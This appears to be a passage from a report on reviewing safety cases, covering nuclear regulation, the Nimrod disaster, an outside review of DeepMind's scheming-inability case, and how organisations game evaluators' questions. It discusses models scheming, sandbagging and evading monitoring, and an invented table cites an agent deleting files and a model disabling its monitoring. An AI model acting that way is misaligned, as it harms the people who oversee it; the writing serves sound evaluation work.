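A safety case reviewer starts from the developer's written account of how its claims depend on each other. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors, in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), that this account should lead from claims through arguments to evidence. A claim is an assertion, for example that a pump will keep running in a flood. The evidence might be a test report, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the report to the claim. A reviewer can question each part. The claim may be too vague to be proved wrong, the test may not have happened as reported, or the argument may fail because the pump was tested in a dry workshop, which doesn't show that it would run in a flood.

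### From a claim to its questions

A defeater can attack a claim in two main ways. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot write working malware, because it failed fifty tests. A customer who gets the model to write some *rebuts* the claim by showing that it is false. If the reviewer learns that the model was tested without tools that customers have, this *undercuts* the claim, which may still be true but has lost most of its support. The developer can answer an undercutting defeater with better tests, but a rebutting one usually forces it to change the claim or the model.

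The philosopher Douglas Walton provided a systematic way to look for defeaters. He catalogued common types of argument and attached critical questions to each. For an appeal to expert opinion, the questions include whether the person is an expert in the relevant field, whether other experts agree, and whether the opinion rests on evidence. For an argument from analogy, the questions are whether the conclusion holds in the familiar case, whether the two cases differ in ways that matter, and whether a similar case turned out differently.

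An analogy of this kind plays a large part in a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that outsiders examined a year later (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). DeepMind argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. One step was the claim that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to succeed. DeepMind's reason was that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. Walton's questions about analogies then become:

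- **Is it true of employees?** How often have insiders caused severe harm at companies with ordinary oversight, and how skilled were they at hiding it?
- **Do models differ from employees in ways that matter?** Who reviews the code a model writes, and can they keep up with how much it produces?
- **Did a similar case turn out differently?** Has anyone caused severe harm under ordinary oversight without hiding anything?

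To answer these questions, a developer needs incident records and details of who checks the model's work. But the questions test the arguments the developer has made, so a reviewer who relies on them may still miss a hazard the developer left out.

### How nuclear regulators press for answers

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lists common problems that its inspectors have found in safety cases, and reviewers can turn several of them directly into questions. In one, the writers assume early on that two safety systems are far enough apart to survive the same fire, and later sections treat this as fact. An inspector who traces the later statement back to its source will find that nobody has demonstrated it. In another, a company assembles a large safety case from many documents, approves each one separately and assumes that the whole is therefore fit for purpose.

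ONR is also wary of expert judgement, which it says usually gives a "positive" answer supporting the claim. Its guide says that experts using sound judgement must sometimes conclude that a claim cannot stand without improvements to the plant. An inspector could therefore ask when the company's expert last rejected a claim. If the expert would have approved this claim whether or not it was true, the approval is no evidence for it (a likelihood ratio of 1).

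Some companies move problems they should have solved to a list of future actions with uncertain dates. ONR wants inspectors to assume that a plant is unsafe until someone proves otherwise. It also tells them to make sure companies deal with the causes of repeated problems, since a poor document may be a sign of a poor process. The guide is a record of experience and does not give the frequency of each problem or the share that inspectors catch.

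When ONR assesses a new reactor design, it sorts its questions into three levels. A *regulatory query* asks for clarification or more information and does not necessarily mean anything is wrong. A *regulatory observation* identifies a potential shortfall that needs work, and the designer publishes a plan for resolving it. A *regulatory issue* concerns a shortfall serious enough to stop ONR from accepting the design. The designer therefore knows how much depends on each answer, and a vague reply to a serious question delays approval.

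In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sends applicants formal requests for additional information. Oklo applied in 2020 to build and operate a small reactor called Aurora. In January 2022 the NRC refused the application because Oklo had not supplied enough information about, among other things, the worst credible accident and which components were important to safety. An applicant has to show that its design is safe, so the NRC could refuse without finding the reactor unsafe. Oklo was free to apply again.

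Outside evaluators of AI models rarely have a regulator's power to refuse approval. METR could ask Anthropic for more detail and publish its disagreement, but it could not stop a release. The power to refuse also helps only if someone reads the answers.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. Between 2001 and 2005, the Nimrod's makers and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the aircraft to find and deal with such catastrophic hazards.

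The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, and his report, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". On his recommendation, the ministry created a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. Its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* sets out what the safety case got wrong about the part of the aircraft where the fire started. The last column of the table below adds where a reviewer could have looked.

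| What the safety case stated | What was true | Where a reviewer could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither | The aircraft or its drawings |
| The hot air duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning | Any experienced crew |
| Insulation kept the outside of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing in others | The aircraft or its ground crew |
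| A leak from a fuel coupling was a one-in-a-million event per flying hour | By 2006 operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight | Maintenance records |

To find these errors, a reviewer needed to check the statements against the aircraft or ask people who flew and repaired it, but hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base knew that the safety case existed. Studying the logic of the argument would not have revealed the errors, because it would have been reasonable to count a fire suppression system as protection if the area had had one.

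Other failings were visible in the reports themselves. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work and left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct was both. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems gave its customer the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's Nimrod team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed it off without reading any of them. The ministry's team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated the duct fire "tolerable".

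A simple question such as "Which hazards are still open?" would have been enough to prevent this, if the person asking had then compared the answer with the reports. All three organisations assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was "safe anyway". Because none of them had tested that assumption, their three approvals gave little more assurance than one would have done.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. He knew where the fire had started, which makes the hazard look more obvious than it may have looked beforehand among many others. But there had been a clear warning in November 2004, when a duct connected with the same hot air system ruptured on another Nimrod during work on the safety case.

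Haddon-Cave recalled in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), that the handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session "on a warm afternoon". He also said of safety cases in general that many were too long to use, and that consultants who might never have seen the equipment often wrote them. He said audits tended to check whether people had followed the process and seldom whether the argument was any good. He recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that authors would not start by assuming the equipment was safe, and giving the people who operate and maintain it a major role in writing them.

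In December 2009 Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures (BAE Systems, *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, 2009).

The Military Aviation Authority also passes on warnings from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. One is about diagrams with a box containing the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and a reference to a list of hazards. A reviewer has to open the list to find out whether the claim is true, even though the box looks like the end of the argument. Kelly also warned that organisations often overlook the skill of challenging a safety case, although they recognise the skill of writing one.

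### An outside review of an AI safety case

The six people who reviewed DeepMind's case each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months altogether. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents, so they had much less contact with the developer than METR had in its reviews of Anthropic. They used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, and Bloomfield co-wrote the review.

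DeepMind argued that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, would need two abilities to cause severe harm. The first is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. The second is basic situational awareness, which includes knowing and being able to use facts about itself and its surroundings. DeepMind also argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities, based on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

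Each reviewer first read the paper alone and wrote down any doubts. Together, these notes contained many of the concerns that the team later developed, and it was already clear that the case was incomplete. Reviewers with more experience of AI, model testing and safety assurance spotted problems more easily.

Over the next six weeks, two reviewers went through every element of the argument in structured steps. Each took one branch, then criticised the other's work. The resulting appendix lists 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already identified ten of them in its paper, including the possibilities that the model had deliberately underperformed and that commercial pressure would weaken oversight. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had neither estimated these risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

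The structured work also made vague doubts precise, such as the suspicion anyone might have on a first reading that the tests of situational awareness were narrow. The reviewers found that nine of the eleven tests required the model to realise that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file, and they counted only about three distinct tests among the eleven. They judged that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and that two counted weakly against it.

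The reviewers also checked whether the evidence matched its labels. DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph in the paper containing the analogy with employees. The diagram cites "expert consensus", with two sources, for the claim that a model would need situational awareness, but one of those sources also describes ways a model could go wrong without it.

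Finally, the reviewers drew up their own model of the system that DeepMind might deploy. Its eleven components included memory, access to tools, safety monitors and the people who approve the system's actions. DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model, but other components could supply what it lacks. For example, a language model that cannot work out where it is running could get that information from its instructions.

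The structured steps also left out some of what the first reading had found. When the team returned to its early notes, it found four significant points that nobody had developed:

- The case dealt with whether the model could scheme, and not with how likely it was to try.
- It treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, although a model might have it in part.
- A model needs no stealth if the monitoring does not work.
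- DeepMind called its argument one about inability, but partly relied on human oversight to control the model.

The third point concerns the central part of DeepMind's argument. A team is less likely to lose track of such points if it keeps its first notes and goes back to them, as this one did.

The review suggests that structured steps and careful reading find partly different things. It doesn't show that structure works better, because the same people did both and already had a list of doubts to develop when they started the structured steps. Another six weeks of unstructured reading might have produced as much.

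### How strong are the objections?

The reviewers asked versions of all three of Walton's questions about the analogy with employees, though they did not use his list. They looked for people who had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight. In two such cases, no one needed to hide anything to cause the harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

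These examples are weaker than they appear. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in its paper, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital lost less than half the $1 billion threshold. CrowdStrike's outage exceeded it, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. However, DeepMind had elsewhere described severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale, and an outage might not fit that description. Both cases were also accidents. They show that a single approved change can do great damage, which a saboteur could exploit, but they don't show that saboteurs often get such changes approved.

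The reviewers briefly mention a third case, at the French bank Société Générale, where a trader deliberately concealed his positions and the bank lost billions of euros. This case is closer to what DeepMind had in mind. To use it against DeepMind, a reviewer would have to show that the trader was much worse at concealment than the most skilled humans.

Two reviewers also tried to weigh the test results using confirmation theory, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. The exercise made them examine the evidence from different angles, but its outputs "were not directly useful". They gave no numerical scores, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. Scores also would not have settled the main disagreement, which was about whether the tests measured the right thing. The reviewers instead rated the results in words, as moderate support for the claim that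 the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tests and weak support for the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. The analysis was still of some use, because it includes the observation that nine tests followed one pattern.

A more serious objection is that the reviewers may have held a research paper to the standard for a deployment decision. They acknowledge that they applied that standard even though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment. DeepMind's published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, but DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to this type of risk exploratory.

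The reviewers faulted DeepMind for publishing no hazard log, no numerical risk targets and no account of which Google staff would use the model. A company should have these before it relies on a safety case, but a paper proposing a new method could reasonably leave them out. The reviewers also listed departures from the rules of a particular notation for safety cases, which are faults only if DeepMind meant to follow those rules. Their most demanding standard comes from industries such as aviation, where the most critical systems may need a failure probability of around one in a billion. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence from independent, realistic tests alone would take about three billion tests in a row without a failure, so a set of sixteen falls far short.

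Other criticisms apply whatever the paper's purpose. Nine tests that measure nearly the same thing should not count as nine separate tests, and a diagram should not cite examples that the paper does not contain. DeepMind's main claim was also too broad for its argument. In the diagram, DeepMind claims that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text mostly discusses harm through scheming. A manager who read only the diagram could be more confident than the paper justified.

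More contact with DeepMind would have saved the reviewers much of the work. They spent time defining severe harm, modelling the system and working out routes to disaster because they had no documents from DeepMind on these subjects. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing, as the NRC did with Oklo. DeepMind might also have had good answers to some of the 20 defeaters, as Anthropic had to some of METR's objections.

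All the reviewers' concerns came from reading DeepMind's argument and comparing it with public information. If DeepMind had misreported a test result, the reviewers would probably have missed it, because they did not rerun the tests or see the logs. The people responsible for the Nimrod, by contrast, had access to the aircraft and its crews but made little use of it. A good review needs both a critical reading of the argument and a check of its facts.

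### Does any of this improve safety?

There is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, found hardly any serious research on whether safety cases do more good than the same effort spent on other safety work. The main study they found relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their experience. They describe reports of successful projects as little more than "detailed anecdotes". All three work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern method, so they had no obvious reason to play down its success.

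The effect of safety cases is hard to study. Companies rarely publish them or share data about them, and few managers would pay to run the same project twice, once with a safety case and once without. The effect probably also depends on the type of system and the organisation. Where serious accidents are rare, it could take decades to notice that a method had halved them.

Habli and colleagues want researchers to compare safety cases with rival approaches, such as detailed standards that prescribe specific technical measures. They think it is not enough to test whether safety cases have an effect, because safety cases always cost money, and that is already an effect. They also want researchers to find out how safety cases work when they do. Writing the case may help engineers understand their own system. If so, a company that pays consultants to write it, or has software generate it, may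 get a better document but lose that benefit.

Safety cases might also do harm. The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Barrett and colleagues tried to counter this by following her advice that reviewers try to show the system is unsafe. This probably helps expose weak claims, but it can also lead reviewers to overrate counterexamples, as the Knight Capital case suggests.

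Habli and colleagues point out that the lack of evidence does not mean safety cases are ineffective, and that most other safety activities have the same problem. Still, without that evidence, a customer or regulator should not be reassured merely by hearing that an AI model has an independently reviewed safety case, since the Nimrod had one too, at least on paper.

It is easier to test whether reviewers find faults than whether they prevent accidents. Researchers could plant known faults in a safety case, including false statements about the system, gaps in the reasoning and missing hazards, then give it to teams that use different review methods, much as Porter and Votta did with software specifications. Some teams could have only the document, while others could also question the developer's staff and inspect records. The results would show which kinds of fault each team missed and whether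 access to staff and records was worth the effort.

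## How do respondents learn to answer?

Developers also learn from the questions what reviewers look for. METR published the ten assumptions it put to Anthropic about Claude Opus 4, so any developer that expects a similar checklist can prepare for it. A developer might search its training records, which would improve its answers and teach it more about its model. It might instead only polish its wording. That is gaming, which means improving the answers without improving what the questions were meant to measure.

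Companies can reuse stock text, give replies that are only technically true, or answer a narrower question than the one asked. They can let lawyers or communications staff write the answers, rehearse employees before the evaluator interviews them, or negotiate the wording of the questions beforehand. They can also improve their practices only while someone is watching. Most of these methods have innocent uses. A lawyer, for example, may correct a careless claim. The invented answers below illustrate four of the methods.

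| Technique | Question | Answer that avoids the problem | Answer that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock text | How did you handle your last serious safety incident? | "We have a mature incident process with clear escalation paths." | "In March an agent deleted a customer's files. We cut off its access after 40 minutes. The review is attached." |
| True to the letter | Did outsiders test the model before release? | "Yes, two independent organisations had access before release." | "Yes, but they had three days with an earlier version, and we released the model before they reported." |
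| Narrowed scope | Has any of your models tried to disable its monitoring? | "No released model has done so in customer use." | "Yes, a research version did so twice during internal coding work." |
| Legal drafting | Have you relaxed any safety requirement this year? | "We continually refine our framework as the science develops." | "Yes. In June we stopped requiring a second evaluation before internal use." |

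Every answer in the third column could be true, so an evaluator who looked only for false statements would find nothing wrong.

### Dodged questions on earnings calls

Researchers have measured evasion most thoroughly on earnings calls, where managers of listed companies take questions from financial analysts. Zakolyukina, Gow and Larcker (2019), in *Non-Answers During Conference Calls*, used a program to detect explicit non-answers and found them in reply to about 11% of questions. Overfelt (2021), in *What Executives Are Really Saying When They Dodge Questions*, describes the three kinds the program detects: the manager refuses to answer, says they can't, or offers to talk after the call.

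The true share of dodged questions is probably higher than 11%, because the program misses replies that change the subject. The measured rate has been stable over time, so managers do not seem to have learned to refuse more often. They could still have become better at half-answers without affecting this figure.

Half-answers are hard to identify. *EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026) sorted replies from earnings calls into direct, intermediate and fully evasive. In one intermediate reply, a manager who was asked about joint ventures and acquisitions praised the company's balance sheet and said it continued to evaluate opportunities. Two people independently labelled 100 replies and disagreed on 11, ten of which involved the intermediate category. The four best AI classifiers in the comparison also did worst on this category, though newer models may do better.

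It is also common to mistake a hedged but direct answer for an evasive one. Just over half of the errors made by the researchers' own classifier were direct answers that it labelled intermediate, typically because the manager had hedged. One manager, asked whether something was still expected to happen, replied that the company did expect it "to occur soon". An evaluator who treats every qualification as evasion will penalise careful respondents and teach them to sound more certain than they are.

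Managers are less likely to answer questions about products, especially when competition is strong. The later version of the paper, *Non-answers during Conference Calls* (Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2023), reports more non-answers when a question was negative or complex, or asked for more detail. But analysts may ask their most detailed questions about subjects that managers would avoid anyway, so this finding does not show that evaluators, who need detail, would get better answers by asking vaguer questions.

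Companies were also less willing to answer questions about future performance shortly before they sold shares or bonds, when a wrong forecast could get them sued. This is consistent with lawyers shaping the answers, though the researchers did not observe who prepared them. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, financially distressed companies gave fewer non-answers, presumably because they badly needed investors' confidence. A developer may likewise answer more fully when it needs something from the evaluator.

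In *Analysis of earnings calls*, a study of 1.2 million answers, Wöbbeking reports that a company's share price falls shortly after its managers dodge questions. An AI developer that gives a vague answer in a confidential questionnaire faces no such penalty from investors.

### True only to the letter

Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021) describes a clothing factory in Malaysia where migrant workers had keys to the lockers that held their passports. An auditor who asked whether workers had keys would have got a truthful "yes". But most of the workers told investigators that they needed supervisors' approval and signatures before they could use the keys. A few alleged that the keys were there to mislead auditors.

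The manufacturer denied this and said workers could get their passports at any time. An assessor hired through one of its buyers found no evidence of deception, and several workers said staff had given them their passports for travel. A more useful question would have been when a worker last took out a passport without asking anyone.

Another Malaysian factory may have adapted after an audit. Two workers there told Transparentem, a nonprofit that investigates supply chains, that their employer used to deduct repayments to recruitment agents from their wages and show the deductions on their pay slips. After the audit, they said, workers had to pay the agents directly. The factory denied making such deductions. If the workers' account is right, the new pay slips were accurate, and an auditor could have checked them against the payroll without finding the debt.

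### Rehearsed answers

Job applicants have long practised answering employers' questions. Levashina and Campion (2007), in *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview*, asked 85 students to report anonymously, within a day of a real interview, how much they had faked. About 95% admitted to mild exaggeration or tailoring their answers, 75% to inventing something and 34% to borrowing another person's experience or achievements. Most did so only slightly. On a scale where 1 means "to no extent" and 2 "to a little extent", the more serious kinds of faking averaged 1.62.

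Faking in job interviews seemed to help candidates. Levashina and Campion estimated that a typical first-round candidate who invented nothing and hid nothing had a 31% chance of another interview or an offer, compared with 77% for one who invented things "to a little extent". They warn that accounting for other influences might change these estimates, and the sample was small.

In another experiment, 151 students had practice interviews for a course grade. Some interviewers followed each question with a standard prompt such as "Could you please elaborate?", which raised the average faking score from 1.52 to 1.91. The researchers had expected the prompts to discourage faking, but the students said afterwards that they had taken them as a sign of which answers mattered. Questions about what the students had done in the past produced less faking (1.62) than questions about what they would do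 in an imaginary situation (1.83).

A respondent can tell from a standard prompt that the interviewer wants more, but can answer it without committing to any particular fact. METR, by contrast, followed up with Anthropic about training pressure by asking for details that the company could look up. An evaluator would also do better to ask what happened when the last model failed a safety test than to ask what the company would do if one failed.

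Employers have not found an easy way to discourage faking. In the three experiments reported in *Thou Shalt not Lie!*, none of the countermeasures reduced it, and warnings put some applicants off.

In factories, managers and recruiters may coach workers who are afraid to refuse. Transparentem cites a 2018 survey of 203 factory auditors, 40% of whom said they had met workers who seemed coached. Its own investigators spoke to Bangladeshi workers at two factories in Malaysia, whose owner had asked for videotaped interviews to show that the workers had paid no fees in Bangladesh. Nearly all said recruiters had made them lie on camera by threatening them with the loss of their job and the money they had already paid. One said he had paid 140,000 taka (about $1,650) before recording a statement that he had paid nothing.

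The owner had introduced the videos as a check. Once the recruiters controlled the recording, a worker who had paid was about as likely to appear in a reassuring video as one who had not, so the likelihood ratio fell close to 1. The same could happen if an AI company chose the engineers for an evaluator to interview and sat in on the conversations.

### Tidying up for the inspector

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without notice, but staff know they are being watched once the inspectors arrive. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared older patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after.

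Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. After adjusting for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or roughly 290 fewer deaths among the 245,000 patients admitted in inspection weeks. In major teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points. The improvement disappeared after the inspectors left. The researchers found no significant change in the number of patients admitted, or in infections and other safety measures, so it is unclear what staff did differently. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, Barnett compares the effect to drivers slowing down when they see a police car.

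These hospitals actually provided better care for a week. By contrast, at almost every site that Transparentem investigated in India and Myanmar, workers said managers hid the youngest employees during audits or sent them home. One worker in Myanmar said her manager made her work nights because auditors came during the day. Some factories also keep one set of wage records for auditors and another for themselves. According to Transparentem, the Fair Labor Association reported in 2010 that 40% of the suppliers it had audited that year presented fake wage records. Transparentem also cites a 2020 study by Sarosh Kuruvilla of Cornell University, which found that 45% of more than 40,000 factory audits relied on unreliable or falsified information.

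These figures do not show how common deception is in factories in general, let alone in AI companies. "Unreliable" information may include honest mistakes. Transparentem did not ask every worker the same questions about audits, some workers had seen no deception, and five of the companies it contacted denied deceiving auditors. Still, such accounts make it risky to judge an organisation by a single visit. An AI developer could assign extra staff to review its models' behaviour during a two-week assessment and reassign them afterwards. If the evaluator asks how many alerts staff reviewed last week, the answer may be accurate but unrepresentative. Asking for the figure in each of the past 26 weeks would show the change.

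### Negotiating the questions

A respondent who helps choose the questions may not need to game the answers. Better Work, a programme co-run by the International Labour Organization, inspects clothing factories and publishes some of the results. *Public Disclosure of Supplier Labor Standards* (Li, Kuruvilla and colleagues, 2025) describes how a committee in each country approved the list of standards to publish. Committee members came from factory associations, unions, government and Better Work.

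In Vietnam and Jordan, national law did not let workers form or join a union of their choice. The published results did not cover that freedom, although it is a core international standard. The omission may have been fair, because a factory cannot grant a freedom that the law denies, but a buyer who looked only at the published results would not have learned of the problem. Of the 24 standards that all five countries in the publication scheme disclosed, nine had compliance rates above 99%, so they did little to distinguish one factory from another. Nothing in the study suggests that factory associations pushed for easy standards.

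An AI developer could have a similar effect with one small edit. Suppose an evaluator proposes to ask, "How many times did a model act against its instructions inside the company this year?" The developer reasonably finds this vague and suggests "How many incidents met the threshold in your incident policy?" It could have answered "about 60, mostly minor" to the first question and "none" to the second. The new question is clearer, but the company wrote the threshold that determines which incidents count. The evaluator could accept the change and also ask how many events fell just below the threshold.

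### Ready-made answers

Companies that buy software or online services often send the supplier a security questionnaire about how it protects their data. A supplier with hundreds of customers gets much the same questions repeatedly, so it keeps a library of approved answers. Software can now search this library and draft a complete reply for someone to approve.

Using software to reuse old answers saves work, and an answer checked by an expert may be better than one a salesperson writes in a hurry. But a stored answer can become false when the facts change. Suppose an engineer correctly wrote two years ago that the company encrypts all customer backups, and the company has since added a storage system without encryption. The software finds the old answer, and every new customer receives the same false "yes" although nobody has lied. If customers compare answers, the match will look like confirmation.

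Automatic drafting also makes good writing weaker evidence. A detailed, well-organised answer used to suggest that someone knowledgeable had spent time on it. If software can produce such an answer from any policy document, companies with good and bad security will both send one. Details of actual events, such as the date and result of the last attempt to restore a backup, are still informative if the buyer can check them.

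Many buyers want more than the supplier's word and ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses the supplier's controls over customer data. In March 2026 the anonymous writer DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* that Delve, a start-up that sells software for getting these reports, produced fake evidence for its customers and wrote auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then approved without proper checks. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve disputed the claims and said its reports resembled each other because they used standard industry templates.

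The allegations rest partly on a leaked spreadsheet with links to draft reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post from a compliance company, puts the number of SOC 2 reports analysed at 494. Templates could explain a lot of repeated wording, since two companies that use the same cloud provider may truthfully describe many controls in the same way, but they could not explain test results written before any test. However, the leaked reports were drafts, which may contain placeholder text, so the weight of the allegations depends largely on whether auditors later did the tests and changed the conclusions.

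If the allegations are accurate, some of Delve's customers may have told their own customers in good faith that they had passed an independent audit. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may themselves be liable. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) argues that the case reveals a gap between what a report describes and what happens inside a supplier. Clarence Chio runs Coverbase, a company in the same market, so he stands to gain commercially from buyers' doubts. Such a gap can exist, but one disputed case is weak evidence of how common it is.

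### When knowing the question helps

Preparation can also make answers more accurate. Tross and Maurer (2008), in *The effect of coaching interviewees on subsequent interview performance*, assigned 144 people to three levels of interview coaching and found that those with the fullest coaching got the highest ratings. Those ratings alone don't show whether coaching made the answers more accurate or helped people fool interviewers. Maurer, Solamon and Lippstreu (2008), in *How does coaching interviewees affect the validity of a structured interview?*, studied 146 public safety workers and found that interview scores were more consistent, and better predictors, among those who had been coached.

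The type of coaching matters. This coaching taught people what the interview covered and how to describe their relevant experience accurately, rather than tricks for raising a score. Stemig, Sackett and Lievens (2015), in *Effects of Organizationally Endorsed Coaching on Performance and Validity*, similarly found that the availability of coaching did not make a medical school admissions test predict less accurately. Likewise, an evaluator who explains to a developer what counts as "training pressure" may get a more accurate answer than one who uses the term without explanation.

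Knowing a question in advance can also lead an organisation to fix the underlying problem. The best evidence comes from Better Work, a factory assessment programme. Li and colleagues analysed 5,330 assessments of 1,841 factories between 2015 and early 2020. They compared five countries that began publishing results on the programme's website with Bangladesh and Cambodia, which were not part of that scheme. After publication began, compliance with the published standards rose by 2.5 percentage points more than in the comparison countries.

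Compliance also rose on the unpublished standards, by 3.3 points on those about the same issues as the published ones, such as other forms of coercion, and by 2.6 points on those about unrelated issues. A second statistical method gave larger gains for all three groups of standards. The theory of multitask work would instead predict that factories merely move effort to the published standards, so that compliance with the others stagnates or declines.

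This is encouraging, but Li and colleagues measured compliance by what assessors found, normally in a two-day visit, so a factory could also have improved its score by getting better at hiding violations. Window-dressing aimed at the published standards would hardly explain the gains on unpublished ones, but better concealment in general could. Kuruvilla himself is sceptical about factory monitoring by companies, and *Field opacity and practice-outcome decoupling* (Kuruvilla, Liu and colleagues, 2020) cites growing evidence that it has not brought lasting improvements for workers.

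Hospitals know accreditation standards in advance, but researchers can check the effects of accreditation by counting deaths and infections, which depend less on inspectors' impressions. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* reviews earlier studies, of which 15 found that accreditation improved patients' outcomes, five found no such effect and none found overall harm. However, the favourable comparisons of death rates came from only two accreditation schemes, one American and one Danish. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* reports no significant improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety, and an increase in deaths in hospital. The researchers could not explain the increase, although accredited hospitals may have received sicker patients.

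Even a worse number can be a sign of learning. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* found that one measure of infections rose significantly after an inspection, and suggested that better surveillance might be detecting more of them. An AI developer that reports five incidents one year and 40 the next may have improved its monitoring after an evaluator asked about it. To find out, the evaluator would need to know how much activity the developer monitored each year.

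### What is known about AI developers

There is very little direct evidence on how AI developers learn to answer. In the closest examples, OpenAI repeated survey answers, which may be stock text, and Anthropic said its work with METR had sped up training changes, which may reflect useful learning. Evidence from job applicants, factory managers and executives on earnings calls shows what people do when they want to pass, but not how often a developer's staff do the same.

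Better evidence would come from comparing changes in answers with changes in practice. An evaluator could ask the same question in two successive years and collect the relevant records both times. If the company reported in the second year that it inspects what its grading systems receive, but the logs showed the same number of inspections as before, only the answer would have improved. An evaluator could also ask several developers two questions on the same subject, one published and one unpublished. If the developers' records supported their answers to the published question much more often than their answers to the unpublished one, they probably prepared for the published question rather than for the risk it concerns.

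Successive drafts of an answer would show what lawyers and communications staff changed. They might remove an unsupported claim, which makes the answer more accurate, or replace "twice in May" with "rarely", which makes it harder to check. Researchers could also repeat the hospital study at a developer by comparing how many alerts staff reviewed, or how many releases they delayed, in the weeks before, during and after an assessment. All of this requires internal records from before the evaluator arrived, which the developer would have to keep and agree to share.

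## Can interviews reveal what written answers hide?

In an interview, an employee has to answer without a lawyer's draft or a colleague's help. The evaluator may still not notice when the employee is lying, because people are bad at detecting lies. In *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined results from 24,483 people who judged whether others were lying. Without training or special aids, they told lies from truth 54% of the time, when guessing would have got 50%. They recognised 61% of true statements and 47% of lies.

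According to *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), people fail to detect lies mainly because liars behave much like everyone else. Training evaluators to watch for nervousness would therefore achieve little. A more promising approach is to ask questions that liars and honest people answer differently, or to compare the answers with evidence.

### Questions that nobody has rehearsed

In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij and colleagues (2009) interviewed pairs of people, each person separately, about a lunch they said they had eaten together in a restaurant. Some pairs had eaten there and others were pretending. The interviewer first asked questions that liars would expect, such as what they had done in the restaurant. The interviewer then asked less predictable ones, such as where they had sat in relation to the front door, and had them draw the layout. Lying partners' answers matched each other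 less well than honest partners' answers did, but only on the unexpected questions. By comparing these answers, especially the drawings, the researchers could correctly classify up to 80% of the participants.

That figure comes from comparing two accounts afterwards. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018) tested whether interviewers notice signs of lying during the conversation. Sixty students walked across a campus to fetch boxes from another building, while sixty others had five minutes to invent a story about doing so. Ten doctoral students then interviewed them without knowing who was lying.

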